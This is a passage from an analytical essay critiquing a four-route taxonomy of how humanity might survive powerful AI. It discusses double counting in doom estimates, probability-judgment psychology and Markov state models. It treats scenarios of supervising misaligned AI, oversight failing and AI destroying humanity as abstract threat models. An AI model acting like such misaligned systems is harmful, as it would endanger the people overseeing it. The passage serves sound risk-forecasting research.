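Cappelen and colleagues treat other overlaps the same way. Their definition of alignment rules out both plateaus, but they also mention a weaker definition, under which alignment means only that AI would be easy to align if it became powerful. That could be true even if a ban stopped anyone from building such AI.

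Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, also reads the routes loosely. For Svarc, a survival story is any claim that cannot be true if both premises of the argument for doom are true, and several such claims can be true together. Cappelen and colleagues say that these choices of definition don't affect their estimates, because they judge each layer assuming the earlier ones have failed.

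### When one boat is not enough

This argument works for the castaway because either boat could have taken her all the way home. In a sequence, each protection covers only part of the journey. Suppose company 1's boat can take her only as far as a sandbank, which the tide will cover by evening, and company 2's boat can reach the sandbank but not the island. She gets home only if both boats come. If each still has an independent 50% chance of coming, her chance of survival is 25%.

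Now that she needs both boats, rather than either one, her estimated chance depends on what it means for company 1 to fail. If it means that company 1's boat never comes, then company 2 cannot help her when company 1 fails, and company 1 cannot get her home by itself. Someone who judged each company separately would therefore give her no chance. But if failing means not taking her all the way home, company 1 always fails, and company 2's chance of success includes the days when she is waiting on the sandbank, which gives the right answer of 25%.

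In one possible future, people supervise extremely powerful, misaligned systems for ten years and then replace them with aligned ones, which keep humanity safe for the rest of the few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues do not explain how to classify a sequence like this, and their definitions allow at least three readings.

On a **strict reading**, a route must explain humanity's survival for the whole time that extremely powerful AI exists. Alignment cannot explain it, because for ten years the systems had goals that would have led them to destroy humanity, and only supervision stopped them. Oversight cannot explain it either, because it worked for ten years, while Cappelen and colleagues describe it as technology that keeps the risk low for many thousands of years "no matter how capable or misaligned AI systems become". This future therefore fits neither route. Under the formula, the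 failure of all four routes means doom, so this future would count as the destruction of humanity.

On a loose reading, a route counts even if it protected humanity for only part of the time, so the same future fits both oversight and alignment. If we sort futures by their end state, as with the 30-year ban, this one fits only alignment.

One could preserve the strict reading by adding a fifth class for every other way of surviving. Dung notes that such a class makes any list complete by definition, but objects that nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains. This objection is easier to answer for sequences, because people are already working on some of the plans that belong in the extra class, so we know a good deal about what it would contain. Naming those plans and estimating their probabilities separately would be better than leaving them in a class called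 "other".

### Which combinations cause trouble

A sequence that begins with a plateau is easier to classify. A 30-year ban followed by aligned superintelligence counts as survival by alignment when judged over a few thousand years. This holds even on the strict reading, because no extremely powerful systems existed during the ban and all the later ones were aligned.

The same is true of a company's pause or a technical stall that ends in alignment. In all three combinations, the label "alignment" hides the earlier protection, even if alignment would have failed without it.

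Imperfect oversight breaks the four-way division only if people need help with alignment research from systems that could destroy humanity, which is also when the plan is most dangerous. If the supervised systems are too weak to threaten humanity, supervising them may improve the research, but humanity doesn't need that supervision to survive. If people could finish the research with systems as limited as those METR reviewed in 2026, the future would count simply as alignment.

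How to classify an accident that leads to a lasting ban depends on the same question. In the Crucial Scenario, the system of 2030 can destroy a small city but not humanity. If its discovery led to a lasting ban, the future would be an ordinary cultural plateau. But if people caught a system that could have destroyed humanity, shut it down and then banned all others, extremely powerful AI would already have existed, so this could not be a plateau as Cappelen and colleagues define it. People would have survived the first system through oversight and avoided facing another through the ban.

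Combinations in which AI systems hold one another in check cause a different problem, because the protections can work at the same time. If aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones, humanity is safe partly because of the aligned AIs' goals and partly because the misaligned ones are restrained. Sorting by end state doesn't help, since both protections still operate at the end. A standoff among misaligned AIs is even harder to classify, and Cappelen and colleagues now accept multipolar survival as a fifth route.

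So three of the six combinations fit the division without much difficulty, two fit it only under some conditions, and the last needs a new class.

### The order of the layers and the order of events

The formula puts its layers in a logical order, which can differ from the order in which they happen. Automated alignment research, for example, needs oversight before alignment, and an AI nanny or a pivotal act needs alignment before a halt.

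*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how protections against AI could fail, includes a similar warning about its own diagram. The diagram shows barriers failing one after another, but the text explains that this is only one possible progression. Containment and intervention may operate together, and some dangers bypass a barrier entirely. For example, a person can misuse an AI that follows instructions perfectly, so the danger need not begin with an alignment failure.

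Forecasters can calculate the layers in any order, as long as each layer keeps the same definition. In the two-boat example, the castaway's danger was the same whichever company came first. Forecasters have trouble when they picture events in one order and fill in the rows in another.

In the earlier example, oversight has a 90% chance of lasting until the hand-over, and the system people then accept has an 80% chance of being aligned, so the plan succeeds in 72% of futures. If all those futures go in the alignment row, that row already includes an estimate of how well oversight will work, although the oversight row comes later.

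The remaining 28% of futures go on to the oversight row. In 10 of those 28 percentage points, oversight has already failed and humanity is gone. In the other 18, people have accepted a misaligned system, and oversight would have to catch a system they have just decided to trust. Even if oversight caught every such system, it would succeed in only 64% of the futures that reach this row. Forecasters who treat oversight as a backup that is still fully available after alignment fails will probably expect too much from it.

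### Three ways to sort a future

A common way to remove overlaps between classes is to put them in a fixed order and assign each case to the first class it matches. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans. Its first category covers deaths that nobody intended, and the next four cover deaths intended by states, other institutions, individuals and AI itself, in that order. If states and companies both set out to kill in a war that wiped out humanity, the war would go under states.

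This rule puts no disaster in two categories, but a different order would give different results. It also doesn't record which events happened first. Time matters more for combined survival routes, and three natural rules take it into account: sorting by the first route that acts, by the end state, or by the full path from one to the other. The table applies these rules to the six combinations over a few thousand years, assuming that each plan works. The last combination takes two rows because its versions differ so much.

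| Combination | First route to act | End state | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause by developers | Cultural plateau, in a loose sense | Alignment | Pause, then alignment |
| Long international ban | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Ban, then alignment |
| Technical slowdown | Technical plateau | Alignment | Stall, then alignment |
| Imperfect oversight | Oversight | Alignment | Oversight, then alignment |
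| Near miss that leads to a lasting ban | Oversight | Cultural plateau, in a loose sense if the system was extremely powerful | Oversight, then ban |
| AIs that keep one another in check | Multipolar survival | Multipolar survival | Multipolar survival throughout |
| Aligned AI that enforces a lasting halt | Alignment | Alignment and a ban together | Alignment, then an enforced halt |

Sorting by the first route is most useful to people deciding what to do soon, because the four plans that end in alignment begin very differently. A ban first needs diplomats and inspectors, while supervised research first needs people who can monitor AI systems. A government or company with a few years to prepare has to know which of these it will need first.

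The rule is less useful for estimating how humanity will survive in the long run, because the first protection could be very minor. If even OpenAI's 11-day pause counted, every future in which humanity survives from now on might begin with a cultural plateau. To avoid this, we would have to count only protections without which humanity would have been destroyed, and these would be hard to identify even afterwards.

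Sorting combinations by end state suits the question Cappelen and colleagues ask, about survival over a few thousand years, because it identifies what has to keep working once the bridges are gone. Most combinations have a single end state, so the sorting is close to a partition. But the classification can change with the time horizon, as it did for the 30-year ban, and the rule can't distinguish the first four rows of the table. A forecaster using only this rule could not tell whether alignment was likely in any case or only if governments first agreed on a ban.

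A plan is best described by its full path. Forecasters can then estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps worked, and see which step is weakest. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that when people choose a safety strategy, the probability of doom given that strategy may matter more than the overall probability of doom. Describing the full path makes the strategy clearer.

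The drawback is the number of paths. Even if a future uses each of the four routes at most once, there are 64 possible sequences, and many more if a pause can end and begin again. Nobody can estimate them all separately with much confidence. A practical compromise is to sort by end state first and then split the largest classes by path. Alignment could have separate entries for futures that reach it after a ban, after supervised research, or with no bridge. Futures that used several bridges would need their own entry to avoid double counting.

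### Harm that builds up under a plateau

So far, a plateau has counted as safe for as long as it holds. Vredenburgh questions this, using a distinction between two kinds of risk that Kasirzadeh introduced in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

A **decisive risk** is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a takeover by a superintelligence. An **accumulative risk** is the risk that smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that these smaller harms can be the familiar social risks of AI, including misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, also makes this distinction, and its examples of accumulative risks include the concentration of power and people's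 growing dependence on machines.

Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so early problems did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock could bring down the system, and no single bank had caused this weakness.

If AI is dangerous in this way, a technical plateau might not end the danger, because companies, governments and armies could continue to adopt AI systems that had stopped improving. According to the four-layer model, humanity has nothing more to fear from AI once the first layer works, but Vredenburgh argues that people would still have to change how they used the systems they had.

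Accumulative risk also makes it harder to rely on accidents to bring about a ban. A weakened society may absorb every small shock until one of them is fatal, so there may be no earlier accident large enough to prompt a ban. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring how fragile society is becoming, much as central banks run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a crisis.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include accumulative risks because it covers a long time. By their definition, weak systems that slowly caused extinction would count as extremely powerful, so there would have been no technical plateau. They add that a risk can be accumulative even if the final disaster is sudden. For instance, AIs might slowly gain power and then destroy humanity all at once.

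This reply preserves the division but makes a plateau much harder to recognize. People could see that AI had stopped improving and still not know whether they were on a plateau, because that would depend on what existing systems did to society over the following centuries. Evidence about chips, data or algorithms may show that progress will stop, but to estimate the chance of a technical plateau, forecasters also have to judge whether AI would be harmless at the level where it stopped.

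A temporary ban raises the same problem. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so harm from those models could build up while researchers worked on alignment. If that harm eventually destroyed humanity, then by Cappelen and colleagues' definition the models would already have been extremely powerful when the treaty began, so the ban would have come too late. A longer ban leaves more time for this to happen, so its length matters even if nobody breaks the treaty.

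Accumulative risk also makes it harder to distinguish destruction by AI from destruction by something else. The final shock might be a war or a pandemic that a healthier society would have survived. Svarc interprets the paper as requiring AI to be responsible for the disaster in some non-trivial way, which could include such a case. Cappelen and colleagues leave a related example open, saying that if a weak AI slightly helped an already powerful terrorist group to destroy humanity, one could attribute the destruction to another cause.

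### Why no single decision looks dangerous

Vredenburgh also doubts that careful reflection would lead governments to ban AI. The precautionary principle, which one might expect them to follow, roughly forbids policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm, but it does not specify whether to judge each decision alone or a whole series together.

Suppose each of a hundred new uses of AI adds an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers them one at a time may approve them all, since each brings large benefits and very little risk, but together they create a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh points out that decisive risks can build up this way too, if each new system is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

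Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but think an ideal regulator could avoid it. Developing AI this year makes society more dependent on it and so makes it harder to stop next year, and the regulator should include that effect in this year's risk. At some point the risk would exceed the principle's limit, and the regulator should then impose a ban. They accept that in practice it would be hard to tell when that had happened.

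### A useful division, not the only one

Cappelen and colleagues call their list of four routes conceptual engineering, which means designing concepts to serve a purpose. They consider the routes useful for explaining how humanity might survive and for deciding what to do, but not uniquely correct, and they expect later work to refine or add to them.

In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues already stretch the routes to cover some strange cases. They would count an intervention by God, aliens or the operators of a simulation to save humanity as a very special case of oversight. They would treat people uploading their minds and merging with AI as a special case of alignment, though they quote the jurist Richard Posner's remark that we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us.

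The poor fit of some combinations is therefore only a minor objection to the list. It matters more whether the list still helps people decide what to do, and sequences cause a problem for that use. Cappelen and colleagues match each route with its own measures, such as accident leveraging for a cultural plateau and better monitoring tools for oversight.

A combined plan may need several of these measures, often in a particular order. A government that classified a 30-year ban by its end state might fund alignment research but neglect the inspectors needed to enforce the ban until the research was finished.

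## Double counting and missing probability

Misclassifying a combined future matters mainly when someone estimates P(doom). Leaving the future out makes the estimate too high, and counting it under two routes makes it too low.

### Three estimates from the same beliefs

Suppose both plateaus have failed, so that extremely powerful AI exists. An estimator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is aligned from the start. If it isn't, people have to supervise it, and there is a 60% chance that their supervision lasts ten years. There is a 50% chance that researchers have solved alignment by then, in which case aligned systems take over from the human supervisors and keep humanity safe. Otherwise people have to keep supervising for the rest of the few thousand years, and they have a one-in-three chance of succeeding. If supervision fails at any point, AI destroys humanity.

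| What happens | Share of futures | Does humanity survive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is aligned from the start | 30% | Yes |
| Supervision lasts until AI is aligned | 21% | Yes |
| Supervision lasts permanently | 7% | Yes |
| Supervision fails within ten years | 28% | No |
| Supervision fails later | 14% | No |

P(doom) is therefore 42%, and the usual method of multiplying the chances of failure can give the same answer. If the alignment row covers every future that ends with aligned AI, alignment succeeds 51% of the time. Oversight prevents doom in 7 of the remaining 49 percentage points, or one in seven, so multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.49 × 6/7, or 42%.

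The estimator could easily get a different answer from the same beliefs by considering only whether AI will be aligned when people first build it and, if not, whether they can supervise it permanently. The chances are 30% and 10% (7 of the 70 points in which AI starts out misaligned), so P(doom) comes out as 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The extra 21 points are the futures in which supervision lasted until AI was aligned, which the estimator has counted as doom despite believing that humanity survives in them.

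Now suppose the estimator remembers the bridge and gives alignment its full 51%. At the oversight row, they recall that supervision has a 60% chance of working and calculate 0.49 × 0.4, or about 20%, which is less than half the right answer.

The 60% is the chance that supervision lasts ten years when AI starts out misaligned. Using it in the oversight row treats ten years of successful supervision as permanent and includes futures that the alignment row has already counted as safe. Correcting only the first of these errors lowers the figure to 40%, because supervision helps humanity survive in 28 of the 70 points. P(doom) is then 0.49 × 0.6, or 29%, which is still 13 points too low because of the double counting.

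These errors also distort the overall estimate. The alignment fan thinks both plateaus fail in 72% of futures. With the beliefs in this example, the alignment fan's overall P(doom) is 30%, but leaving out the bridge would raise it to 45% and counting the bridge twice would lower it to 14%.

Routes can overlap without causing an error, as long as anyone adding their probabilities subtracts the overlap. In the example, alignment helps humanity survive in 51% of futures and oversight helps in 28%. Both figures are correct, but their sum of 79% counts the 21% of futures that need both routes twice. Subtracting that 21% gives 58%, the share of futures in which humanity survives.

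These shares also don't measure how much humanity would lose without each protection. If nobody could supervise misaligned AI, survival would fall from 58% to 30%. If people could supervise it but never align it later, survival would fall only to 44%, assuming they still had a one-in-three chance of supervising it permanently. The loss is 14 points instead of 21 because permanent supervision would save a third of the futures that later alignment would have saved.

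### Bounds from above and below

The 63% estimate illustrates Dung's criticism that an incomplete list of routes gives only an upper bound on P(doom). Dung's example of an omitted route was a world of many competing AIs, but leaving out a bridge has the same effect.

The result is an upper bound only if the figures for the listed routes are right. Double counting makes those figures too high, which is why the estimator got 20% when the true answer was 42%.

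Cappelen and colleagues leave adding a catch-all row for "other survival stories" as an exercise for readers, but such a row faces Dung's objection that nobody can estimate its chances without some idea of what is in it. To get from 63% to 42% with a catch-all row, the estimator would have to give it a one-in-three chance of saving humanity without knowing how it would do so. Broadening the existing categories doesn't help either, because an estimate reflects only the scenarios the estimator has thought about, even if the category logically contains others. Someone could define alignment to include systems that people align after ten years of supervision, but an estimator who still pictured only AI that was aligned from the start would still write down 30%.

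Dung's own solution is to also estimate P(doom) with the traditional method, which is to describe particular ways AI could destroy humanity, such as misalignment or deliberate misuse, and estimate how likely each one is. Adding these estimates gives a lower bound on P(doom), because there may be other dangers nobody has thought of. As with the survival routes, each estimate has to leave out the futures that earlier ones have counted.

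Critch and Tsimerman divide AI disasters into five categories that cover every possible case, and they point out that humanity has to prevent all five to survive. These categories could serve as a starting list, but an estimate based on them can still be incomplete. "Deaths that nobody intended" is a kind of catch-all, and an estimator will probably include only the accidents that come to mind.

In the invented example, someone who considered only the chance that supervision fails within the first ten years would get a lower bound of 28%. The right answer lies between this and the upper bound of 63%.

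Dung adds that the two bounds can be checked against each other. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, at least one must be wrong. This test would catch the estimate of 20%, which is below the lower bound of 28%, but it would narrowly miss the estimate of 29%, which involves the same double counting.

### The party guest

Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to your party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate the chance of each. The friend might stay away for some other reason, so you have only an upper bound on the chance of attendance. In practice the method works fairly well, because you know why people miss parties and a reason that wasn't on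 your list would be surprising. (In this comparison, the reasons for staying away correspond to survival routes, and the friend's arrival corresponds to doom.)

This is a reasonable reply to a worry about unknown routes, but it doesn't cover sequences, which combine known ones. Suppose the friend may have a slight cold, and the babysitter may have to leave early. The friend would come despite one of these problems but not both. If you consider each problem separately, you will rightly decide that neither alone would keep the friend at home, but you will miss the chance that both happen. If each has an independent 30% chance, there is a 9% chance that the friend stays home because of two problems that were already on your list.

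Similarly, ten years of supervision would not save humanity by itself, and alignment would come too late without that supervision. An estimator can understand both fully and still overlook that together they could save humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues say their routes cover most of the plausible ways to survive, especially if oversight includes scalable oversight. This broader definition adds AI-assisted alignment research to the list, but it also makes double counting more likely, because the research counts as oversight and the aligned systems it produces count as alignment.

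The comparison with a party is also limited because most hosts have seen plenty of guests fail to turn up, while no one has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. People may therefore be less able to tell whether their list is nearly complete, and psychologists have found that they judge this poorly even for familiar things.

### What people do with missing branches

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment on this question that they published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree had six main branches for why a car might not start (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

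The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch. One group of 93 saw the full tree. Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the main branches missing. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the categories shown probably didn't cover everything.

People moved only a small part of the missing branches' share to "all other problems". If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved all of it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average did only somewhat better when they took the same test.

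| Group | Branches removed | Expected share for "other" | Actual share | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This result is the most relevant to P(doom) because, if the same thing happens with survival routes, people who see a shorter list will think survival is less likely overall, even if the list includes a row for "other".

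Suppose the estimator who arrived at 63% added such a row and filled it in about as well as the people in these experiments. Between 16% and 41% of the missing 21 points would move into it, and P(doom) would fall to between 54% and 60%, when it should fall to 42%.

The researchers compared the groups' answers with one another and not with repair records, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. The full tree may have led people to overestimate the probability of some unusual causes.

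Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also report that people don't move all of a missing branch's probability to "all other", and test three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes belong in which branch, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Any of these could affect readers of a list of survival routes, particularly one written by experts.

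### Why detail changes the answer

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Describing an event in more detail, which they call unpacking it, usually makes it seem more likely, while unpacking the alternative makes the event seem less likely.

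In their theory, each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

judged probability of A = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

When an event is unpacked into parts, the parts usually have more total support than the whole event had. Suppose someone finds doom and survival equally plausible, gives each a support of 10, and so puts P(doom) at 50%. They then read about four survival routes and give each a support of 4. Survival now has a support of 16, and P(doom) falls to 10/26, or 38%. If they also read about four kinds of AI disaster and gave each a support of 4, P(doom) would return to 50%.

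Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among 59 doctors at Stanford. They described a young woman with abdominal pain and asked half the doctors to estimate the chances of two diagnoses and of "none of the above". The others got the same list with three more diagnoses added. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" an average total of 69%.

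In another test, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv considered a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living one to ten years, or living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

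The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Half of 149 medical students in Toronto estimated the chance that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half estimated the chance that the same patient would die there. Their average answers, 78% and 21%, added up to almost 100%. So it may matter little whether someone asks for the chance of survival or the chance of doom, but which of the two they break into parts matters more.

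Cappelen and colleagues break survival into four routes but say they will not examine exactly how AI would destroy humanity. According to support theory, this should make survival seem more likely than if they had described survival and destruction in equal detail. Leaving survival routes off the list should make survival seem less likely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for P(doom).

Later experiments on unpacking gave mixed results. Experienced planners of searches for missing people showed the usual effect, becoming more confident that a person was outside the search area after listing ways the person might have left it. But unpacking a category into unlikely examples can make the category seem less likely. A list of far-fetched ways to survive, such as rescue by aliens, might therefore make readers more pessimistic.

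### When a story is too convincing

People may also overestimate the probability of a combined route because it makes a good story. An example is a future in which governments ban dangerous AI, researchers solve alignment and the ban ends smoothly.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), call the underlying mistake the **conjunction fallacy**: judging that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In one of their examples, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but the two events together can't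 be more likely than the break, because every future with both events includes a break.

Unpacking an event into the ways it could happen and adding steps to a story both add detail, and both tend to make the event or story seem more likely. But unpacking doesn't change the event's probability, while each added step lowers the story's probability or leaves it the same. A list of six plans is therefore a better reason to raise one's estimate of survival than a vivid account of any one of them. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is easy to picture because each step explains the next, but the whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step would probably succeed.

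Multiplying the chances of each step keeps a persuasive story from seeming likelier than it is, but it can introduce a different error. People are often reluctant to give any step a chance near 100%, and a long enough series of cautious figures always has a tiny product. Ten steps at 80% each have only an 11% chance of all succeeding. This makes people too pessimistic when the steps are parts of a survival plan, and too optimistic when they are failures of separate layers of protection. The number of steps should depend on the plan, and each figure should assume that the earlier steps have already happened, so some figures should be close to 100%.

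Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For P(doom), this would mean describing the ways a ban could collapse in as much detail as the ways it could lead to alignment. This would probably reduce the advantage of a well-told story, but it would not reveal a possibility nobody had thought of.

### States instead of routes

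A more thorough way to avoid double counting is to describe humanity's situation each year and the chance that it changes by the next, instead of assigning whole futures to routes. Engineers call this kind of model a **Markov process**. A handbook from the Netherlands' Committee for the Prevention of Disasters by Hazardous Materials (1997) covers it alongside fault trees and event trees, which set out sequences of events.

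A simple version for AI needs four states:

- **Halted:** a ban, a pause or a technical stall is preventing extremely powerful AI.
- **Supervised:** extremely powerful, misaligned AI exists, and people are keeping it in check.
- **Aligned:** extremely powerful AI exists and is aligned.
- **Lost:** AI has destroyed humanity.

The next table gives invented chances of moving from one state to another in a year. The 5% chance of losing control of supervised AI matches the earlier example, since it gives supervision about a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

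| State this year | Halted next year | Supervised next year | Aligned next year | Lost next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 92% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Supervised | 2% | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| Aligned | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lost | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose humanity starts with a halt. After one year, there is a 92% chance that the halt is still in place and a 4% chance that people are supervising dangerous AI. The chance of supervision after two years is the sum of two probabilities: 92% × 4% for a halt that gives way to supervision in the second year, and 4% × 85% for supervision that continues. The total is about 7%. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

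| Time from the start | Halted | Supervised | Aligned | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 45% | 14% | 29% | 12% |
| 30 years | 10% | 5% | 59% | 26% |
| 100 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 69% | 31% |

Each row adds up to 100% because every future is in exactly one state at a time, so no future counts twice. The last column is P(doom) for each horizon.

The model also includes sequences without listing each one. A ban might lead directly to alignment, or it might end early and leave people supervising AI until they can align it. After a near miss, people might shut down a dangerous system they had been supervising and return to a halt, perhaps several times. Six probabilities of moving from one state to another cover all these paths, since the chance of staying in a state is whatever remains.

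An estimator can then see how much a measure would help overall. With these numbers, humanity's long-run chance of survival is 69%. Halving the yearly risk under supervision, from 5% to 2.5%, raises it to 76%. Doubling the chance of reaching alignment during a halt, from 3% a year to 6%, raises it to 78%. The estimator can calculate both gains without deciding whether to attribute them to oversight, alignment or a ban.

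To use the model, the estimator has to judge six yearly probabilities, which is harder than it looks because small errors build up over time. The estimator also has to say which state the world is in now. If no existing system can yet threaten humanity but no ban or lasting barrier is in place, the world doesn't fit any of the model's four states, and the model needs another state for ordinary progress.

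A more serious problem is that the chances depend only on the present state, not on how long it has lasted or what came before it. So researchers are no more likely to solve alignment in the thirtieth year of a halt than in the first, and ending a halt is no more dangerous after decades of improvement in chips and algorithms. The usual solution is to divide a state in two, for example into halts before and after researchers have solved alignment, but even one such division raises the number of figures from six to 12. Letting the chances change from year to year would be more realistic if AI is becoming harder to monitor, but the estimator would then have to forecast those changes too.

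A longer list of states might include a standoff among many AIs, and destruction by something other than AI. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war between the US and China that starts because of their race to build AI, before either has built a powerful one. The four-route calculation could easily count this future in P(doom), since no barrier or ban stopped AI development and neither alignment nor oversight prevented the destruction. Cappelen and colleagues suggest subtracting the chance of destruction by other causes from the total. A state model can give those futures a separate column.

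Estimators still implicitly assign a probability of zero to any change they don't think of. The model above, for example, assumes that aligned AI stays aligned forever. If the AI instead had a 0.01% chance of destroying humanity each year, the results for the first century would hardly change, but the chance of surviving three thousand years would fall from 69% to about 51%.
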